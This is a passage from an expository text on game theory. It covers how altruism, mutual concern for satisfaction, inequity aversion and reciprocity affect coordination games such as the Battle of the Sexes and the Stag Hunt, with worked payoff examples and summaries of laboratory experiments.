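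Altruism is more useful here if the players differ in it and both know this. Powers and colleagues point out that unequal weights can make a symmetric game asymmetric. Suppose player 1 has λ = 1/2 and player 2 is selfish. The losses from deviating alone are 3.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2 when they match on A, and 2.5 and 3 when they match on B. The products of these losses are 3.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so B is risk dominant. If player 1's weight is above 1, both players prefer B, which makes it payoff dominant. The difference in altruism resolves the coordination problem, but always in favour of the less altruistic player, so each has an incentive to seem selfish.

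An altruistic player 1 values a match on the middle film, M, at 2 + 2λ and a match on A at 3 + λ, so prefers A when λ is below 1. At λ = 1 player 1 is indifferent between all three matches, and above 1 prefers B. M is not the sole favourite of either player at any λ. Moving from A to M takes 1 from player 1 and gives 1 to player 2, so an agent who gives another's payoff less weight than its own will not want to move.

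Altruism even weakens the reason selfish players have for choosing M, which is that M is risk dominant. In a choice between M and A, the product of the losses from deviating is (2 + 2λ)² for M and (3 + λ)(1 + 3λ) for A. The product for M is larger by (1 − λ)². This gap shrinks from 1 for selfish players (λ = 0) to 0.25 at λ = 1/2 and disappears at λ = 1, where M is no longer risk dominant. If the players then randomise over all three films, they meet only a third of the time.

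If M instead increased the total payoff by giving each player 2.5, player 1 would prefer it to A at any λ above 1/3. Altruism of this kind leads players to favour compromises that increase the total payoff, but not ones that only divide the same total more equally.

### When altruism makes things worse

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), the economist Kenneth Corts argued that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish agents have none. He also argued that, even without such problems, agents who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can produce lower total welfare than selfish agents.

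In an example of the first argument, two friends live at opposite ends of a city, and each can stay home for the evening or visit the other. The host enjoys a visit more than the visitor does, because the visitor has to travel.

| The visit | Player 2: stay | Player 2: visit |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: stay | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1: visit | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Selfish friends both stay at home, since staying is better whatever the other does. Suppose instead that both have λ = 1/2. If player 1 expects player 2 to stay at home, visiting is worth 3.5 and staying only 3. If player 1 expects a visit, staying is better. There are now two equilibria, each with one visitor, and either brings a total of 6 instead of 4. But if each friend expects the other to be at home, both go visiting, find nobody there and receive nothing.

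Altruism can also lower the total when each player has only one sensible choice. Suppose player 1 can keep the proceeds of a joint project or share them, while player 2 can work or shirk.

| The project | Player 2: work | Player 2: shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: keep | 8, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: share | 7, 4 | 0, 8 |

If both players are selfish, player 1 keeps the proceeds and player 2 then works, for a total payoff of 9. If both have λ = 1/2, player 1 prefers to share whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then shirks, because shirking raises player 2's own payoff from 4 to 8, and this gain of 4 exceeds half of player 1's loss of 7. The total falls to 8. If both have λ = 1, player 1 shares and player 2 works, for a total of 11. In this game, the total payoff is therefore lower with moderate altruism than with none, and highest with full altruism.

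According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, selfish players can receive higher payoffs than mildly altruistic ones even in a symmetric two-player game with a unique symmetric equilibrium. Altruism reliably raises the total payoff only if each player's best action does not depend on what others do. Otherwise, a change in one player's preferences also changes how the other responds, and that response can outweigh the direct benefit.

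### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer use altruism to measure how much self-interest hinders players from reaching the highest total payoff. They add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α that makes some outcome with the highest total payoff a Nash equilibrium. They count only equilibria in which no player randomises.

The selfishness level of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a player's gain from abandoning mutual cooperation divided by the resulting fall in the players' total payoff. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the player gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2, which corresponds to λ = 1/3, as before. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2.

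A larger group can raise or lower the selfishness level. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by c and raises every other player's by b, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). If c is 1 and b is 2, this falls from 1 with two players to 1/9 with six, because each act of cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game where contributions are doubled and then divided equally among all players, the level instead rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because contributors get back a smaller share of what they put in.

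The level is infinite for some games, such as Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. At the output that maximises joint profit, a firm that produces slightly more gains a noticeable amount while total profit barely changes, so no finite weight on total profit can remove the incentive to produce more.

The Battle of the Sexes has a selfishness level of zero because both matches are equilibria with the highest total payoff, even without altruism. The level is also zero in Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the film game with a middle option. A low selfishness level therefore does not mean that players will coordinate easily, because it measures only whether a good equilibrium exists.

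Apt and Schäfer also considered the smallest α at which every equilibrium has the highest total, but found it unpromising because it is often infinite. In one of their examples, each player receives 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can increase any payoff by switching alone, however much they care about the total. The smallest α is also infinite for Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, but it is still zero for the Battle of the Sexes, since the total doesn't depend on which film the players see together.

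Bargaining is a more practical case in which a bad equilibrium survives altruism. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, analyses a game in which a seller names a price and the buyer simultaneously sets the highest price they will accept. Suppose the item costs the seller 6 and is worth 10 to the buyer. If the seller asks for 100 and the buyer will accept only a price of zero, they do not trade, and neither player, if selfish, can gain by changing only their own price. An altruistic seller could give the item away, but would lose 6 so that the buyer could gain 10, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 0.6. An altruistic buyer would have to lose 90 so that the seller could gain 94, which requires an even higher λ. The failure to trade therefore remains an equilibrium up to λ = 0.6.

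Rivero-Wildemauwe finds more generally that inefficiency can persist even with substantial altruism, including when the buyer or seller has private information. He contrasts altruists with Kantian agents, who give some weight to how they would fare if the other side adopted their strategy. In the simple trading game, even a slight Kantian concern eliminates the equilibria without trade. An agent who might be either buyer or seller would see that if it demanded a high price as seller but would pay only a low price as buyer, it could not trade with a copy of itself.

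### Caring about another's satisfaction

So far the players have cared about each other's material payoffs. If they care about each other's satisfaction instead, their utilities are interdependent:

v₁ = x₁ + a × v₂

v₂ = x₂ + b × v₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the material payoffs, v₁ and v₂ the utilities, and a and b the weights that the players give to each other's utility. Player 1's satisfaction depends on player 2's, which depends on player 1's, and so on. Substituting the second equation into the first gives v₁ = x₁ + a × x₂ + ab × v₁, and therefore

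v₁ = (x₁ + a × x₂)/(1 − ab)

v₂ = (x₂ + b × x₁)/(1 − ab)

If ab is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so player 1 ranks outcomes and gambles exactly as an altruist with λ = a would, and player 2 ranks them as an altruist with λ = b would. Everything derived above for the five games therefore still holds.

Player 2's concern for player 1 has no effect on player 1's choice. This is a little surprising, since player 2's discomfort at dragging player 1 to film B would seem to give player 1 less reason to go. But satisfaction passes back and forth between the players, which increases the importance of both material payoffs in the same proportion. If a and b are both 1/2, for example, all the utilities are a third higher than under plain altruism. Player 1's utility rises from 3.5 to 14/3 when both see A, and from 2.5 to 10/3 when both see B.

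When ab exceeds 1, the equations can still have a solution, but it no longer makes sense as a description of mutual concern. With a = b = 2, player 1's utility is −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, so each player apparently wants both to receive less. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, explain the problem using an argument by David Pearce. If x₁ falls by 1, player 1's utility initially falls by 1. Player 2's then falls by 2, which lowers player 1's by a further 4, and the losses keep growing. If ab equals 1, there may be no solution. For example, v₁ = 1 + v₂ and v₂ = 1 + v₁ cannot both be true.

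The condition restricts the product of the weights, not each weight. Player 1 can give player 2's utility a weight of 2 if player 2's weight is below 1/2. The weights can also be negative. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis point out in *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) that if ab is below −1, the solution still ranks outcomes sensibly but is not stable. If player 1 loves player 2 with a weight of 2 and player 2 hates player 1 with a weight of −1, any small error in judging each other's utility will grow as the players repeatedly revise their judgements. These revisions converge only if ab lies between −1 and 1.

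Other forms of interdependence can allow more than one consistent set of utilities. Ray and Vohra give an example from Vásquez and Weretka in which each player's utility is the square root of the other's, so both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1. The players' actions alone then do not determine how satisfied they are. Two people who love each other could be happy together or unhappy together in the same material circumstances.

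### Chains of concern

With three agents, caring about satisfaction can lead to different choices from caring about material payoffs. Suppose that agent 1 gives agent 2's utility a weight of a, agent 2 gives agent 3's utility a weight of b, and agent 3 is selfish. Then v₃ = x₃ and v₂ = x₂ + b × x₃, so

v₁ = x₁ + a × x₂ + ab × x₃

Agent 1 has no direct concern for agent 3, but still gives agent 3's payoff a weight of ab. If a and b are both 1/2, agent 1 will give up 1 unit of its own payoff if agent 3 gains more than 4. If agent 1 cared only about agent 2's material payoff, it would give up nothing for agent 3's gain. Each further link in the chain multiplies the weight again, so more distant agents get less weight if every weight is below 1.

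Hostility also passes along the chain. If agent 1 likes agent 2 (a is positive) and agent 2 dislikes agent 3 (b is negative), agent 1 gains from agent 3's losses. If both weights are negative, their product is positive, so agent 1 benefits when agent 3 does well.

Mutual concern changes the weights further. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 give each other's utility a weight of 1/2, and so do agents 2 and 3. Solving the three equations gives

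v₁ = 1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃

Agent 1 now gives agent 2's payoff a weight of 2/3 and agent 3's a weight of 1/3, relative to its own. These weights are higher than the 1/2 and 1/4 in the one-way chain because some of the feedback between agents 2 and 3 reaches agent 1. The rule that λ equals a therefore holds for an isolated pair but not for a pair within a larger group. The feedback also becomes explosive at a lower weight. Two agents can give each other any equal weight below 1, but in this line of three the common weight must be below about 0.71.

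### When every equilibrium is efficient

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Both hunting hare fails this test, as does choosing Low-Low. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium passes it in what they call a game of love and hate. The players may love one another, hate one another or do some of each, but the game must meet four conditions:

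- Each player's utility depends only on the player's own action and on the other players' utilities.
- A small change in the others' utilities never makes a player's utility jump. This is continuity.
- For every combination of actions, the equations for the players' utilities have exactly one solution, and the feedback between them does not explode. Ray and Vohra call this coherence.
- Coherence also holds within every smaller group of players when we fix the utilities of everyone outside it. This is subcoherence, which matters only with three or more players.

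The linear case with two players shows why the theorem holds. Suppose each player's action affects only that player's own material payoff, as when two friends each choose a hobby. Player 1 maximises (x₁ + a × x₂)/(1 − ab) but controls only x₁, so they make x₁ as large as possible. Player 2 likewise maximises x₂, so both act as selfish players would, whatever they feel about each other.

Any other combination of actions lowers x₁ by d₁, x₂ by d₂, or both. If the players like each other, neither can gain. If they hate each other, player 1 gains only if d₂ is large enough compared with d₁, and player 2 gains only if d₁ is large enough compared with d₂. These conditions cannot both hold when ab is below 1. If only one of them hates the other, no change can benefit one without harming the other. Ray and Vohra's proof covers any number of players and does not require linear utilities.

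The result is stronger when all the feelings are positive. Ray and Vohra show that every equilibrium then achieves the same set of utilities, and that this set is best for everyone, so the players have nothing to compromise about.

The theorem requires that actions affect other players only through utilities, and even a shared resource can violate this condition. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example in which Romeo and Juliet each start with one unit of spaghetti and can trade it for money. Romeo gives Juliet's utility a weight of 2, and she gives his a weight of 1/4. In the market equilibrium each keeps one unit, and the spaghetti gives Romeo a utility of 6 and Juliet a utility of 2.5. Both would be better off if Juliet had about 1.7 units and Romeo about 0.3, but neither can reach this allocation by buying spaghetti for their own plate.

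The Stag Hunt violates the condition more directly. A hunter who goes after the stag fails because the other hunter is absent, not because the other is dissatisfied. We can rewrite the game so that utilities appear to depend only on other utilities, but the theorem still does not apply. A stag hunter receives 4 when the other's utility is 4, and 0 when it is 3. Suppose we fill in the remaining values so that a stag hunter's utility rises smoothly from 0 to 4 over this range and stays at 0 below it. If both hunt stag, the equations have two solutions, one where both utilities are 4 and one where both are 0, so the game is not coherent.

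Ray and Vohra show that in any game with an inefficient equilibrium, rewriting the utilities in this way must violate continuity, coherence or subcoherence, so the problem is not due to the particular values chosen here. Hunters who care about each other's satisfaction are in the same position as the altruistic hunters above, because each one's catch still depends directly on where the other goes.

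## Fairness preferences and the choice of the middle outcome

Players who care how equally they share the total payoff have a reason to prefer the middle film, M, while altruists have no particular reason to, because M doesn't raise the total. Economists usually describe a concern for equality with one of three models. All three can make M more attractive, but some also give players a reason to prefer not meeting at all to meeting at a film that gives them unequal payoffs.

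### Three models of fairness

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model in 1999. It starts from a player's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

u₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The α term applies when player 1 receives less than player 2, and the β term when player 1 receives more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 1/2 is indifferent about giving a unit to someone poorer, since this costs 1 and closes the gap by 2. A player with β = 1 would be just willing to throw away a unit to reduce their lead. In larger groups, players average the gaps between themselves and each of the others.

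In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model from 2000, players care about their own payoff and their share of the total, and like an equal share best. A simple version for two players is

u₁ = x₁ − k(s₁ − 1/2)²

where s₁ is player 1's share of the total and k is the strength of the concern. If both receive nothing, s₁ counts as 1/2. The difference from Fehr and Schmidt's model is clearest in larger groups. A member of a group of three who receives exactly a third of the total has no complaint in this model, even if one of the others takes all the rest.

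Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 model describes people who care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off. Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences on networks*, use a general form of it, which for two players is

u₁ = (1 − ρ)x₁ + ρx₂ if player 1 is ahead

u₁ = (1 − σ)x₁ + σx₂ if player 1 is behind

Here ρ is the weight on the other's payoff when player 1 has more, and σ is the weight when player 1 has less. In the case Charness and Rabin emphasised, both weights are positive and ρ is larger, so people help those better off than themselves but help poorer people more. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's model, and setting ρ = σ gives altruism, with λ = ρ/(1 − ρ).

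The models differ most when someone else gains and nobody loses. Suppose both players have a payoff of 1, and player 2's payoff then rises to 3. Player 1's utility rises by 2λ under altruism and, if σ is positive, by 2σ in Charness and Rabin's model. It falls by 2α in Fehr and Schmidt's model and by k/16 in Bolton and Ockenfels's. An inequity-averse player may therefore oppose a change that lowers no one's payoff.

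### The film game with a middle option

The following table gives player 1's utility in the film game with three options.

| Model | Both see A (3, 1) | Both see M (2, 2) | Both see B (1, 3) | Different films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 3 + λ | 2 + 2λ | 1 + 3λ | 0 |
| Fehr and Schmidt | 3 − 2β | 2 | 1 − 2α | 0 |
| Bolton and Ockenfels | 3 − k/16 | 2 | 1 − k/16 | 0 |
| Charness and Rabin | 3 − 2ρ | 2 | 1 + 2σ | 0 |

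In Fehr and Schmidt's model, player 1 prefers M to A when β is above 1/2. When α is above 1/2, player 1 would rather miss player 2 and receive nothing than receive 1 at film B while player 2 receives 3.

Suppose that both players have the same α and β, and that both parameters are below 1/2. All three matches are still equilibria and the players still disagree about which is best, but the case for M is stronger than when the players are selfish. With α = β = 1/4, the product of the losses from deviating is 4 for M and 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for A, compared with 3 for A when the players are selfish. Altruism instead narrowed the difference between the products for M and A.

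If α is above 1/2 and β is below 1/2, each player likes their own favourite film best, but the other player will not go there, so M is the only match that is an equilibrium. If both α and β are above 1/2, both players rank M first, so M is also payoff dominant. Because Fehr and Schmidt assume α ≥ β, anyone who prefers M to their own favourite would also refuse the other player's favourite.

When α exceeds 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 goes to A, player 2 goes to B and they miss each other. This equilibrium is fragile because player 2 will not come to A, so player 1 loses nothing by going to M instead and may meet player 2 there. The same is true of player 2.

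Without the middle film, the players are left with the Battle of the Sexes. If α is above 1/2, player 1 does best to choose A whatever player 2 does. If player 2 chooses A, player 1 gets 3 − 2β from A and nothing from B. If player 2 chooses B, player 1 gets nothing from A and a negative utility from B. By the same reasoning, player 2 does best to choose B. In the only equilibrium, therefore, two players who dislike inequality fail to match and each receive nothing.

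A weaker aversion to inequity also makes matching harder in the Battle of the Sexes. With α = β = 1/4, player 1 should concede only if player 2 is more than 5/6 likely to insist, compared with 3/4 for a selfish player. In the randomised equilibrium, the players see the same film 28 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for selfish players. Altruism raised this figure to 49 per cent at λ = 1/2.

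The deadlock disappears if only one player is strongly inequity averse and the other knows it. A selfish partner then gives way, as they would to any stubborn agent, so the inequity-averse player receives the larger share despite disliking inequality.

### The Charness–Rabin condition

In Charness and Rabin's model, player 1 prefers M to A when ρ is above 1/2 and prefers M to B when σ is below 1/2. M is therefore payoff dominant if, for both players,

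σ < 1/2 < ρ

This explains why the middle film was never an altruist's sole favourite. For that, a player must give the other's payoff more weight when ahead than when behind, and an altruist gives it the same weight in both cases (ρ = σ). We can also write the model as a weighted sum of the player's own payoff, the smaller of the two payoffs and the total. M is then payoff dominant if the smaller payoff has more weight than the player's own payoff. The weight on the total doesn't matter, because the total is 4 at every match.

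The unequal matches remain equilibria unless σ is below −1/2. For instance, with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, player 1 values A at 1.8, M at 2 and B at 1.4. Such players agree that M is best, but if there were no middle film, they would still avoid the deadlock, because neither resents the other's larger payoff and either would go along with the other's favourite.

The simple form of Bolton and Ockenfels's model does not allow for this. The penalty is the same size at A and B, so a player with k above 16 both prefers M to their own favourite and refuses the other's favourite.

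### Fairness in the other games

Inequity aversion changes nothing in Hi-Lo, where the players' payoffs are always equal. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who waits alone for the stag suffers from envy as well as hunger, while one who leaves the other waiting feels uncomfortable about being ahead. Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare if the other's probability of hunting stag is at least

(3 + 3α)/(4 + 3α + 3β)

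This is below the selfish hunter's 75 per cent only if α is less than three times β. It is 64 per cent when α and β are both 1/2, but 77 per cent when α is 1 and β is 1/4, so the same kind of preference can make hunters either bolder or more cautious.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when β is at least 1/4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any α and β, because a player who cooperates alone receives 0 and ends up 4 behind the other. With α = β = 1/2, a player should cooperate only if the other is at least 80 per cent likely to do so.

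Even slight inequity aversion can remove equilibria when players can adjust their actions by small amounts. Rezaei and colleagues study people who invest in something that also benefits their neighbours in a network. In the simplest case, two selfish neighbours want a total investment of 12 units, and every way of dividing it between them is an equilibrium. If they instead dislike inequality, the one who invests more has the lower payoff and wants to invest less, while the other wants to invest more, so only equal investments can be an equilibrium. Altruism would not have this effect, because two equally altruistic players would want a larger total but would have no reason to prefer one division of it. In the film games, slight inequity aversion removes no equilibrium, because anyone who abandons a match loses at least one whole unit of payoff.

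Fairness preferences do not always lead to a fair outcome. In a star-shaped network, where one central player is linked to all the others, an inequity-averse central player must earn more than the others if at least one of them is also inequity averse. Rezaei and colleagues also found in an experiment that groups settled on a predicted equilibrium faster and more often if their members had compatible preferences, for example if everyone disliked inequality. But their payoffs were no more equal or efficient than expected from selfish players.

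### How common strong fairness preferences are

Fehr and Charness conclude that most people have social preferences, but this does not show how many have an α or β above 1/2. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a rough distribution in 1999, drawing on ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They put α at 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent. They put β at 0 for 30 per cent, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent.

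Someone with α = 1/2 rejects any offer below a quarter of the total, which is exactly the share a player receives at the other's favourite film. On these figures, 40 per cent of people would refuse that film and another 30 per cent would be indifferent. Both people would refuse in 16 per cent of randomly matched pairs.

Other evidence casts doubt on the figures for β. *Social Preferences and Coordination* (Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran, 2020) estimated preferences from simple two-player games about dividing money. It found that participants disliked being behind and cared about the total payoff, but found no evidence that they disliked being ahead. Earlier experiments on dividing money also gave conflicting results. *Testing (beliefs about) social preferences* (Chmura, Kube and colleagues, 2005) cites two in which concern for the total or the worst-off mattered more than dislike of inequality,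 and two in which fairness mattered more than efficiency. Choices in coordination games are therefore a better guide to whether fairness helps people coordinate.

### Does an equal outcome attract people?

Schelling conjectured that people who must coordinate will find an equal division prominent. *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, by López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss, reports two experiments that tested this with students in Madrid, 126 in the first and 94 in the second. Each student played six two-by-two games without learning what anyone else had chosen. Every game had two equilibria for selfish players, one with a smaller gap between the payoffs than the other. The researchers counted how often students chose the action from the more equal equilibrium.

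In the first experiment people did so 65 per cent of the time, but in the second only 34 per cent of the time. The results of six of the twelve games suggest why:

| More equal equilibrium | Other equilibrium | Choices of the more equal one |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 120 | 90, 160 | 83% |
| 110, 110 | 75, 140 | 77% |
| 70, 70 | 80, 60 | 54% |
| 75, 65 | 85, 55 | 46% |
| 40, 40 | 90, 100 | 37% |
| 50, 40 | 120, 100 | 6% |

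Most people chose the equal outcome when the alternative was very unequal and brought little or no extra total payoff. They abandoned it when both players could earn much more from the alternative. In a regression on the first experiment's data, an extra 10 points of total payoff in the alternative was associated with people choosing the equal outcome about 3 percentage points less often, and an extra 10 points of inequality with their choosing it about 2 percentage points more often.

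The choice between (70, 70) and (80, 60) is closest to the choice between films M and A, because the total is the same in both outcomes. People were almost evenly split. If we pair every player with every possible partner, both players choose the equal outcome in 29 per cent of pairs and the unequal one in 21 per cent. The other half fail to coordinate, so an equal outcome on its own did not solve the coordination problem.

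Risk dominance complicates the comparison between the two experiments. The more equal equilibrium was also risk dominant in four of the six games in the first experiment, but in none of the games in the second. The risk-dominant action attracted 66 per cent of choices in both experiments, so some of what looked like a taste for equality in the first may have been caution. Caution can't explain all of it, because people often chose the more equal outcome even when it was riskier. In one such game, with equilibria paying (120, 100) and (190, 95), 60 per cent did so.

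López-Pérez and colleagues doubt that people chose equality because they disliked inequality. In the game just mentioned, even a mild dislike of inequality would make the more equal action best whatever the other player did. In one game of the second experiment, no dislike of inequality, however strong, would do this, yet 55 per cent still chose the equal outcome, not significantly below 60 per cent. The researchers caution that this is not a clean test, but the result fits Schelling's idea that equality helps people guess what others will do.

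People may choose an equal outcome even when another outcome would pay both of them more. Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2015), in *The Focality of Dominated Compromises in Tacit Coordination Situations*, gave people with conflicting interests the option of an equal compromise that was strictly dominated in this sense. People still tended to choose the compromise as long as its payoffs were not too low. Bett and colleagues attribute this to the compromise being a focal point that lets people avoid a costly failure to coordinate.

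Equality may also affect how people reason about a game. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden found that people more readily identify the outcome that is best for them jointly if it is also more equal than the alternatives.

When a game is repeated, players can alternate between their favourite outcomes instead of choosing the middle one each time. *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026) examines this choice in a repeated Battle of the Sexes with a compromise option and three levels of payoff asymmetry. In the film game, alternating between A and B gives each player 2 on average, the same as M. Players who judge inequality over the whole series have no reason to prefer either. If they compare payoffs after every film, their average utility from alternating is only 2 − α − β in Fehr and Schmidt's model, so they should prefer M.

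### Do people refuse unequal gains?

When an unequal outcome is better for both players, inequity aversion could keep them from reaching it. Chmura and colleagues tested this at the University of Bonn with 402 people, each of whom made a single decision. Paired players received 225 points each if both chose one action and unequal payoffs if both chose the other. If their choices differed, they received no points. Each point was worth one euro cent.

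In five versions of the game, player 2 received 250 at the better outcome while player 1's payoff ranged from 250 to 475. Twenty pairs played each version:

| Player 1's payoff at the better outcome | 250 | 325 | 375 | 400 | 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1s who chose it | 70% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Player 2s who chose it | 65% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Pairs who reached it | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

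Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that player 2 will become more reluctant to choose the unequal outcome as the payoff gap grows. When player 1 gets 475, player 2 should prefer the equal outcome if α is above 1/9 and refuse the unequal one altogether if α is above about 1.1. But slightly more player 2s chose the unequal outcome as the gap grew. Player 1, who had the most to gain, instead became more hesitant when the payoff rose from 325 to 375.

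Many participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to guess what the other person would do. Chmura and colleagues conclude that the belief that others are inequity averse explains the results better than inequity aversion itself. On this account, player 1s avoided the better outcome because they expected, often wrongly, that player 2s would reject it as unfair.

That explanation is plausible but is based on small groups. The researchers also say that greater inequality makes the better outcome harder to reach, but the number of pairs who reached it did not fall steadily as inequality grew. Thirteen of the twenty pairs failed to match when the better outcome paid both players 250, so inequality can't have been the main reason for failure. In a second experiment, which tested 61 values of player 1's payoff with one pair each, only 31 per cent of pairs failed to match, and 62 per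 cent reached the outcome with the variable payoff.

Gueye and colleagues found that groups coordinated more when payoffs were more unequal. They put 270 people in Montpellier into groups of three, and each member chose whether to take part in a joint project. If everyone took part, the members received 62, 61 and 60 in a low-inequality version and 111, 87 and 60 in a high-inequality version. The third member could always get 60 by staying out, but would receive between 10 and 38 by joining if anyone else stayed out. Each group played ten rounds of both versions.

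In the first ten rounds, all three members took part 28.5 per cent of the time in groups playing the high-inequality version and 11.4 per cent in groups playing the low-inequality version. In comparisons of the same group across both versions, high inequality raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. Groups that began with the high-inequality version also did better over the whole experiment.

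The third member's behaviour is the most revealing, because joining never increased that member's own payoff. When the other two took part, the third member could raise their combined payoff by joining, by 48 in the high-inequality version but only 2 in the low-inequality version, and fell further behind them by doing so. An inequity-averse third member should therefore join less often when inequality is high, whereas one who cares about the total should join more often. In the first ten rounds, third members joined 37 per cent of the time under high inequality and 19 per cent under low inequality.

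Gueye and colleagues take this as evidence of concern for the total payoff. Part of the increase may have occurred because the second member also joined more often under high inequality, which made it less risky for the third member to be generous. Even so, a third member who cared only about their own earnings would have had no reason to join. Separate measures of each person's inequity aversion and altruism did not predict who joined, so preferences estimated from how people divide money may be poor predictors of behaviour in coordination games.

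### Inequality or conflict of interest

In the Battle of the Sexes, each match gives the players unequal payoffs, and they disagree about which match is better. Either feature could explain why people find the game difficult. To separate them, *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) uses a game with unequal payoffs but no disagreement. A couple must meet at one of two pizzerias without communicating. The wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband at either pizzeria, but neither of them cares which one they go to.

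The researchers had 200 students at the University of East Anglia play this and other games on a computer. Each player saw two discs on a table and could claim one, both or neither. If the claims did not overlap, each player received the value of the discs they had claimed; otherwise, both received nothing. A disc could be worth different amounts to the two players, such as £13 to one and £8 to the other. In some games each player had one disc nearby, which gave them an obvious way to divide the discs.

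The researchers calculated how often two randomly chosen players would coordinate:

| Game | With a nearby disc | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs, no conflict | 80% | 46% |
| Pizza night: unequal payoffs, no conflict | 73% | 44% |
| Battle of the Sexes: unequal payoffs and conflict | 51% | 38% |

When there was a nearby disc, inequality reduced coordination by 7 percentage points, an effect that was only just statistically significant. Conflict of interest reduced it by a further 22 points. In games where one outcome was better for at least one player and worse for neither, making that outcome unequal had no significant effect on coordination.

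People accepted even very unequal payoffs in the pizza night game. When one player stood to receive £17 and the other £4, 93 per cent of the disadvantaged players who claimed a single disc took the nearby one. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone with α above 4/13, or about 0.31, should prefer both players to receive nothing. Their 1999 distribution puts 70 per cent of people above that threshold. A player who wanted both to receive nothing could claim both discs, but across all the payoff levels only 9 of the 200 disadvantaged players did so when there was a nearby disc.

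The size of the gap did matter when there was a conflict of interest. In the Battle of the Sexes without a nearby disc, only 21 per cent of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them when the values were £10 and £11. This rose to 73 per cent when the values were £4 and £17. People often failed to coordinate because both gave way when the difference was small and both insisted on their preferred disc when it was large.

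### Why the experiments disagree

Differences between the games account for much of the disagreement. In one of López-Pérez and colleagues' games, the equilibria paid (110, 100) and (90, 90), and the action leading to the equal outcome guaranteed 90 whatever the other player did. If we pair every player with every possible partner, only 16 per cent of pairs reach the better outcome and 35 per cent reach the equal one. Isoni and colleagues point out that a game like this gives people a reason to play safe, which they don't have when every failure to match pays zero. Choosing the equal outcome in this game is therefore poor evidence of a preference for equality.

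Conflict of interest also helps to explain Chmura and colleagues' results. In another version of their game, the unequal outcome paid 375 to player 1 and 200 to player 2, while the equal outcome paid each player 225, so player 2 did better at the equal outcome. Eight pairs reached the equal outcome and four reached the unequal one, making this the only one of the seven versions in the first experiment where the equal outcome was more common. When the unequal outcome was better for both players, 43 pairs reached it and 9 reached the equal outcome.

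Differences between the games do not fully explain the differences in results. About two thirds of Chmura and colleagues' participants chose the unequal outcome when it was better for both players, compared with about 86 per cent in similar games in Isoni and colleagues' experiment. Isoni and colleagues suggest that presenting the game as bargaining over discs, instead of as a table of payoffs, may have helped their participants coordinate. The size of the gains is an unlikely explanation, because their participants coordinated well even when the better outcome was worth only £1 more.

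The experiments support equality as a focal point more than inequity aversion as a motive. An equal outcome attracts people when their interests conflict and they give up little by choosing it, as in the film game with a middle option. But few people seem willing to reject a match just because the other player gets more, so the deadlock that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts for the Battle of the Sexes is probably rarer than their 1999 distribution implies. That distribution came largely from ultimatum games, where someone has deliberately made a low offer. In the pizza night game, neither player chose the inequality, and no available match would have removed it.

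## Reciprocity: preferences that depend on the other's intentions

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game can offer only two divisions of 100 units: 80 for the proposer and 20 for the responder, or the reverse. In a second version, the proposer can also offer 50 each. In both versions, a responder who is offered 20 chooses between that division and nothing for either player. If the responder's preferences depend only on payoffs, as in all the models so far, the response must be the same in both. But *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) reports an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher which found that people are more likely to reject the 20 when the proposer could have offered an equal division.

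Payoff-based models can't explain this because they treat a forced unkind act the same as a chosen one. Models of reciprocity, in which people return the kindness or unkindness they perceive in others, distinguish the two.

### Why utility must depend on beliefs

Knowing what options the other player had is not always enough to judge their intentions. In the Battle of the Sexes, if player 2 expects player 1 to be at film B, going there helps both players. If player 2 expects player 1 to be at film A, going to B deprives them both of a match. Player 1 must therefore consider what player 2 expected.

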